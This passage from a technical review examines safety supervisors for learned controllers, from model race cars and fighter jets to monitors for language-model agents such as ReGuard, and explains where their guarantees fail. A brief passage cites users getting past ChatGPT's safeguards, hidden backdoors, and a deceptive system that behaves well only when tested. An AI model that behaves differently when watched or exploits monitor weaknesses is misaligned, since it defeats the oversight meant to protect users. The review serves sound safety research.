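The group also tested the attack-and-defence version on a physical robot against a human. The robot trained with the supervisor succeeded in seven of ten trials in each role. The best alternative succeeded in five of ten in one role and six of ten in the other, a difference of only one or two trials.

### A small race car

Racing is a demanding test of conservatism because the fastest line runs close to the edge of the track. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) built a supervisor for a 1:28-scale remote-controlled car on a track 80 centimetres wide. The supervisor planned 60 steps, or three quarters of a second, ahead and updated the plan 80 times a second.

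Each plan had to end in a terminal set from which a simple controller could follow the centre line. This set was a region around motion along the centre line at a fixed speed, calculated to work for the whole range of bends on the track. Requiring the car to end exactly on the centre line at that speed would have been safe but very restrictive.

When a person steered with a joystick and deliberately missed corners or swerved towards the edge, the supervisor kept the car on the track. When the person drove sensibly, it barely changed their commands. In a second experiment, a neural network learned to imitate a planner that was too slow to run on the car. The supervisor intervened repeatedly in the first round of training, when the network steered to cut corners, but hardly at all a few rounds later.

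This learning method avoids the problem of the missing signal because the slow planner labels every state the car visits with the correct action. The network learns from that label whether or not the supervisor changed the network's own action. The intervention rate fell as the network learned to copy a planner that stays on the track, so the fall does not prove that supervision had little effect on performance. Lap times with and without the supervisor would have measured that effect directly, but the paper reports none.

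The experiment shows that a supervisor can allow fast driving on a physical machine, but not that it can do so with a robust guarantee. The model had no disturbance bound, and the planner could relax the track limits slightly so that it always found a solution. The proof for the terminal set also did not cover the points where one bend changes into another.

### Human drivers and pilots

When the controller is a person, a supervisor can have drawbacks even if it rarely acts. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared two supervisors in a racing simulator with 83 participants. The first left the driver alone until the last possible moment and then took over completely. The second limited how much of the remaining safety margin a single action could use up, so it intervened earlier, but it corrected the driver's steering, throttle and brakes as little as possible. Both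 used the same learned estimate of that margin, so they differed only in how they intervened. A third group drove without help, although the experimenters told all participants that they might receive some.

Drivers reported more control, comfort and satisfaction with the gradual supervisor than with the late one, although the late one intervenes in fewer states. The gradual supervisor was also at least as safe. Compared with driving unaided, it improved safety and satisfaction without a loss of control or comfort. The experimenters also measured control by how far the applied input differed from the driver's, which reflects how strongly the supervisor overrides the driver as well as how often. The simulator did not move, so the comfort ratings may not carry over to a real car.

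A collision-avoidance system for fighter aircraft has less room for gradual correction, because pilots often have good reasons to fly low and steeply. Hobbs and colleagues include "nuisance freedom" among the properties of a supervisor and discuss whether operators should be able to turn it off. If needless interventions led pilots to turn the system off, it could not save them in an emergency, so its conservatism would reduce safety as well as performance.

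The F-16 rescue of 2016 shows how late such a system can act. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, called for a recovery when the student passed 12,500 feet, again at 11,000 and a third time at 9,000. The system took over at about the time of the third call. Acting at the first call would have left more room, but it would also have interrupted any pilot diving on purpose who meant to pull out at 10,000 feet. The system could wait because its recovery manoeuvre needs relatively little height. A single rescue does not show how rarely the system intervenes without need.

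## Learned supervisors and language models

A robot that works from camera images has thousands of numbers in its state, far too many to compute the value function $V$ on a grid, but designers can train a neural network to approximate it. The resulting supervisor has the usual three parts but no proof of safety. The humanoid robot's supervisor in *FAITH* was also a trained network. Recent methods try to recover part of the guarantee, and some researchers want to extend the scheme to language models, where the disturbance is whatever the user does next.

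### Training a safety value

The network estimates $Q(x,u)$, the smallest safety margin still to come if the machine carries out action $u$ in state $x$ and then does its best to stay safe. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use a common training method. After each recorded action, the software compares the estimate with a target,

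$$R = (1-\gamma)\,g(x) + \gamma \min\Big\{ g(x),\; \max_{u'} Q(x',u') \Big\},$$

where $g(x)$ is the current margin and $x'$ the state that followed. Training reduces the average squared difference between $Q$ and $R$. The largest $Q$ over all actions then serves as $V(x)$, and the fallback policy takes the action that attains it.

With $\gamma = 1$, the target would be the recursion from reachability analysis without a disturbance. A $\gamma$ slightly below 1 makes repeated updates converge but distorts the resulting values. Suppose the margin is −1 in the failure set and 1 everywhere else. A state from which failure is unavoidable in $n$ steps then has a value of $1 - 2\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.98$, which Huriot's group uses, this value is positive when $n$ is 35 or more. Even a perfectly trained network would therefore classify a car that is bound to crash in 35 steps as safe. Raising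 $\gamma$ to 0.999 moves this threshold to 693 steps.

To account for disturbances, designers train a second network to choose them. It learns to lower the value that the fallback policy learns to raise, so the two networks play the pursuit game by trial and error. Seo and Bajcsy (2026) point out in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* that this training is not guaranteed to reach the true solution of the game. A poor fallback policy makes the safe set too small, which reduces performance, while a poor disturbance network misses the worst case and makes the safe set too large.

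### Where the proof breaks

The induction fails for a learned value function. An exact value function $V$ satisfies the recursion, so the fallback action leads from any state with $V \ge 0$ to another such state under any disturbance within the bound. A network satisfies the recursion only approximately. Training keeps its average error small over the sampled states, but the induction requires the inequality to hold at every state the machine might reach. A single region where the network overestimates the value is enough to break the induction, and a controller that earns reward there may well find that region.

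An extra margin only partly repairs the proof. If the network's error is at most 1 centimetre everywhere, the supervisor can require an estimated value of at least 1 centimetre, which ensures that the true value is non-negative. But the fallback policy comes from the same network, which can underestimate the best action and overestimate another by 1 centimetre each. The policy may therefore choose an action whose true value is 2 centimetres lower than the best action's. In the worst case this happens at every step, and a supervisor that acts ten times a second loses 20 centimetres in a second. The designer would need a separate proof for the fallback policy.

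### A threshold that follows the errors

Huriot's group assumes the network will make errors and adjusts the supervisor's caution to match them. Their method, Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi), builds on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses a predictor's past errors to estimate a range for its next error. The basic technique requires data whose order doesn't matter, which rules out the successive states of a moving car, so ACoFi uses a version for time series that continually corrects itself.

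After each step, the software calculates $R$ from the new observation and records how far $Q$ had overestimated it. The supervisor passes the learned controller's next action only if

$$Q(x,u) \ge q_t + \gamma\varepsilon + (1-\gamma)\,g(x),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the safety value the designer wants to keep and $q_t$ is a quantile of the recorded overestimates. About a share $\alpha_t$ of them were larger than $q_t$. If the next overestimate also exceeds $q_t$, it counts as an error, and the software updates the share:

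$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. With a target $\alpha$ of 0.2 and a learning rate $\lambda$ of 0.05, each error lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and each step without an error raises it by 0.01. Several errors in quick succession push $q_t$ to infinity, and the fallback policy takes over.

The long-run share of errors then satisfies

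$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\lambda}{T\lambda}.$$

If $\alpha_1$ is also 0.2, errors can make up at most 37 per cent of the first 100 steps and 21.7 per cent of the first 1,000. This upper bound falls towards 20 per cent as the number of steps grows, however the disturbances behave.

The software checks for errors by comparing the network's estimate mainly with the same network's estimate one step later, so an error is not the same as a collision. If the network consistently overlooks an obstacle, the two estimates agree, and the software registers no error until the current margin itself shrinks. The bound also allows the one error that causes a crash, and it does not certify the fallback policy. Huriot and colleagues call the result a soft guarantee. They also note that a negative estimate does not prove that failure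 is unavoidable, so an error may be harmless.

The paper restates the bound as a share of the steps the learned controller handled, but this does not follow. The bound allows errors on 20 per cent of all steps, and all of those errors may occur while the learned controller is in control. In the harder of the two tests, the fallback policy was in control 42 per cent of the time, so the bound would allow errors on about 35 per cent of the remaining steps.

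The easier test used a simulated car that had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles, which it saw only in pictures from above. The experimenters then disturbed its speed and steering by up to 100 per cent, although training had included no disturbance. The table shows how many of about 600 steps had a learned safety value below the threshold, averaged over 16 runs:

| Conditions | No supervisor | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
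|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Speed disturbed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Steering disturbed | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Both disturbed | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

The car always reached its goals. In the harder test, with movable obstacles and 1,000 steps per run, there were 140 unsafe steps with a fixed threshold and 36 with ACoFi. The car reached about the same number of goals per run with either supervisor, 1.16 and 1.20 respectively, but reached 5.92 without one. Unsafe steps are again those with a low learned value. A supervisor that requires higher learned values will record fewer low ones, so these results show that the threshold adapts but provide little evidence about collisions.

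### Worst cases inside a world model

A learned supervisor that works from images usually relies on a world model, a network that compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. Disturbances are hard to define in a latent state because adding 1.5 to its 400th number, for example, may correspond to nothing that could happen, whereas adding 1.5 m/s² to an acceleration has a physical meaning.

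Seo and Bajcsy's method, LUCID, lets the disturbance network alter the world model's prediction within two limits. The altered prediction must stay close to the original in Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the states it produces must resemble those in the training data. To set the first limit, LUCID runs the world model on recorded trajectories it was not trained on and notes the largest divergence between prediction and observation in each. It then sets the limit so that a new trajectory of the same kind will stay within it throughout with a chosen probability, such as 99 per cent. It calibrates the second limit similarly.

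They first tried this on a simulated car with three state variables, for which a grid gives the exact answer. In one version the car's steering command randomly changed sign, and in the other its position drifted:

| Supervisor | Sign flips: unsafe states rated safe | Sign flips: safe states rated unsafe | Drift: unsafe states rated safe | Drift: safe states rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance network | 13.0% | 0.6% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
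| LUCID | 4.6% | 3.7% | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| LUCID, divergence limit doubled | 2.2% | 12.6% | 0.7% | 73.3% |
| LUCID without the resemblance limit | 0.1% | 38.1% | 0.0% | 75.9% |

The calibrated limits give a good balance between optimism and excessive caution. But even in this system, which is small enough for a grid, LUCID classified about one unsafe state in 20 as safe. In closed-loop tests with the disturbance network, 3.8 per cent of runs failed under sign flips and 2.1 per cent under drift. Without the network, the rates were 11.4 and 21.8 per cent.

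In a simulated task, a robot arm had to slide one block onto another without knowing the block's mass or friction. The supervisor cut one learned controller's failure rate from 54 to 19 per cent and raised its success rate from 44 to 73 per cent. Without the resemblance limit, the supervisor was so pessimistic that the robot never completed the task. When a physical arm served a fried egg from a spatula whose surface the experimenters varied with tape, the failure rate fell from 44 to 13 per cent. In a separate test with 20 trials per method, choosing among eight candidate action sequences by their worst plausible outcome raised the robot's success rate from 35 to 70 per cent.

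Seo and Bajcsy list several reasons why these results fall short of a guarantee. The calibration holds on average over trajectories like the recorded ones, not in each situation. The limits enter training as penalties, so the disturbance network can exceed them. It also cannot produce an outcome that the world model never learned to represent. A problem they do not list is that their formula averages over the next states in the worst prediction, so even an exact solution could miss one disastrous outcome among many good ones.

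### Staying where the model is certain

LUCID's disturbance network may not invent unfamiliar states. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, deal with unfamiliar states differently and count them as failures. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, starts with some recorded data and a definition of failure, then repeats four steps:

1. Train several networks to predict the next state. Where they disagree, the model counts as uncertain.
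2. Train the supervisor inside this model to avoid both failures and uncertain regions.
3. Train the controller under the supervisor, using the model and new experience from the environment.
4. Add the new data and start again with a larger region of certainty.

The supervisor outputs a vector that determines which actions are allowed. Its direction separates permitted from forbidden actions, and its length, between 0 and 1, sets how strict the limit is. For a single motor with commands from −1 to 1, a value of 0.25 permits every command from −0.5 upwards, while 0.75 permits only those from 0.5 upwards. The machine then carries out the permitted action closest to the proposed one. When the experimenters had the supervisor learn the coefficients of the inequality directly, instead of using this compact description, it did not become reliable.

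Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a simulated cart that had to balance a pole while driving to a goal at the edge of its permitted range, and on a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state variables and six actuators. On the cart, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once in each of ten training runs. In both tests, it had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the methods it was compared with, which started with the same amount of experience. It performed the task at least as well as the other safety methods, but worse than a method without any safety mechanism. On the walker, its performance stopped improving, and Eisele and colleagues suggest that the region of certainty is hard to expand in systems with many variables.

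The intended property is that, according to the model, the machine stays safe with high probability for a limited time. This holds for the real machine only to the extent that the model is accurate where it is treated as certain. Agreement between the networks is evidence of accuracy but not proof, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

### A conversation as a controlled system

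Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, propose supervising chatbots and other AI systems in the same way. Suppose a child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food, and it recommends putting a bowl in the microwave. The sentence is harmless in itself, but the child might choose a metal bowl. A supervisor that looks ahead to the child's next action would change the advice to a microwave-safe bowl. The parts of the scheme correspond as follows:

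| Part | Quadrotor | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| State | Altitude and vertical speed | The AI system's internal representation of the conversation |
| Action | Thrust | The next utterance or online operation |
| Disturbance | Unexplained acceleration | What the user says or does |
| Disturbance bound | ±1.5 m/s² | The actions a user might take in this situation |
| Failure set | Floor and ceiling | Representations that indicate possible harm to the user |
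| Fallback policy | Full thrust | A policy for replies that aims only to avoid harm |

They distinguish a person's values, which the system should promote, from critical needs, which it must never violate. Only the needs define the failure set. Their theorem has the same form as the one for machines. If the monitor rates the initial state as safe and the user's actions stay within the bound, the system's representation never enters the failure set, whatever the language model proposes.

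The theorem requires a monitor that correctly predicts whether the fallback policy will work. The ideal monitor in the paper does not quite do this, because its formula averages over what the system might observe next. If nine out of ten observations lead to a value of 1 and the tenth to −1, the average is 0.8, so the monitor would permit an action that leaves the safe set one time in ten. A robust monitor would have to use the lowest value instead of the average.

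### Tests with language-model agents

Bajcsy and Fisac later worked with Pandya, Bland and colleagues, who built such a supervisor, called ReGuard (*From Refusal to Recovery*, 2025). The group trained a small language model, with one billion parameters, to estimate the safety value from text and generate the fallback actions. The model learned from the outcomes of simulated runs, such as collisions, rather than from labels on individual sentences. Training included no adversary or disturbance bound, so it did not aim at a robust guarantee.

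In the main test, a model read a description of a car's surroundings and chose whether to steer left, right or straight. The table shows what happened when each system drove the car on its own:

| System | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional network that knew the exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

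ReGuard performed nearly as well as the network with exact positions, so the text preserved most of the information needed for safety. The general-purpose models had no training on the task, and newer ones might do better. ReGuard's monitor was much less reliable than its driving. It detected only 56 per cent of the actions that led to failures the fallback policy could not prevent. The monitor overestimated ReGuard's ability to recover, and the safety proof does not hold when it makes this kind of error.

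ReGuard also achieved the highest success rate when the group used it to supervise three other language models without retraining it. A supervisor modelled on Llama Guard, a program that classifies text as safe or unsafe, had fewer failures, but only because the simulation ended when it refused to act, whereas a real car would have kept moving. Adding a good recovery policy to this classifier barely helped, because it looked only one step ahead and often detected danger too late.

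In a second setting, an agent could remove up to five items from a shopping cart to bring the total below 50 dollars. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight carts, while the untrained version of ReGuard's model succeeded with five. The difference of two carts is too small to support a strong conclusion.

In the third test, ReGuard advised a driver simulated by another language model. When it gave advice only in situations it rated as dangerous, the failure rate fell from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent. For a driver who listened only to urgent warnings, the rate fell from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent. The experimenters had told ReGuard the correct manoeuvre each time, so this tested whether it could persuade the driver, not whether it could find a safe action. The second result shows how much weaker a supervisor becomes when a person can ignore its commands.

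Pandya and colleagues also point out that their method needs a simulator that gives reliable information about harm, and no such simulator exists for many of the tasks people give AI agents.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader research programme with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model. This evidence can be a formal proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm or, if neither is available, an estimate of such a limit that becomes more accurate with more computation.

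A robust supervisor fits this description, with the model and disturbance bound as its world model and the failure set as its specification. The programme is more general because it also includes proofs about the AI system itself and specifications other than a set of forbidden states. It also requires more of the world model, which must cover every future effect relevant to the specification, with a safety margin where possible.

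Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in a very capable system. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A developer could also hide a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find, and a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. They accept that tests can support modest claims, such as that a car that drives a million miles without needing help probably fails less than once per million miles. Even this is weak evidence, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of driving that far without needing help. The estimate may also become invalid if other drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars.

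They compare the situation with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. This supports the case for theory, but engineers knew what a bridge had to withstand and what counted as a collapse. The main dispute is whether they can know the equivalent for a general AI system.

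### From machines to people

For a quadrotor, altitude and speed are enough to predict what an action will do. Nobody has a similar list of variables for a conversation, whose consequences depend on the user's intentions, health and surroundings. Bajcsy and Fisac argue that the supervisor does not need the true state. It can use the AI system's internal representation, which stands for all the situations consistent with the conversation so far, and large models learn very general representations. The driving test supports this for a simple world that a paragraph can describe completely. But the theorem guarantees only that the representation stays outside the failure set. If the user never mentions that the bowl is metal, this can hold while the microwave catches fire, unless the supervisor allows for every kind of bowl.

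The disturbance bound is harder still. If it allows users to do anything, almost no helpful reply is safe, because someone could misuse it. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore make the bound adjustable. A designer could exclude users who knowingly harm themselves and use a language model to generate plausible reactions to each reply. They note that aircraft collision avoidance also relies on assumed limits to what the other aircraft can do. However, physics limits an aircraft's thrust and turning rate, whereas the excluded users may be the ones most at risk. Generated reactions also reflect common behavior rather than the worst case. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that how pessimistic the bound should be is an open problem.

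Language models also have no equivalent of full thrust. Refusing to answer is safe when someone asks for bomb-making instructions, but not when an agent is steering a car or a person needs urgent medical help. Proponents reply that the theorem holds for any fallback policy, and that a weak one only makes the supervisor intervene more often. This is correct if the monitor accurately predicts when the fallback will fail. ReGuard's monitor often failed to do so, even in a simple driving game. The reply is more convincing for digital tasks that an agent can interrupt or undo, such as an order it has not yet paid for.

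Finally, someone has to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that harm and causation are hard to formalise, but they cite theoretical proposals and suggest using several specifications at once or definitions for particular settings. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest four sources for a definition: rules that society sets, common sense extracted from language models, direct feedback from users, and needs inferred from a user's behaviour. They offer anecdotal evidence for using language models: GPT-4 identified the danger of a metal bowl in a microwave from a written description. It answered that a bowl in a microwave was generally safe, if the bowl was suitable, when shown a picture of one. They also admit that a chatbot may not detect when a racist remark has hurt someone.

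A failure set that comes from a language model can contain that model's mistakes, and if the supervised system had similar training, both may miss the same harms. A narrow definition of failure avoids this problem but covers fewer harms. For example, a payment service could guarantee that a shopping agent never spends more than 50 dollars by rejecting any larger total. This check needs no neural network or model of the user, but it would still let the agent buy the wrong medicine for 20 dollars.
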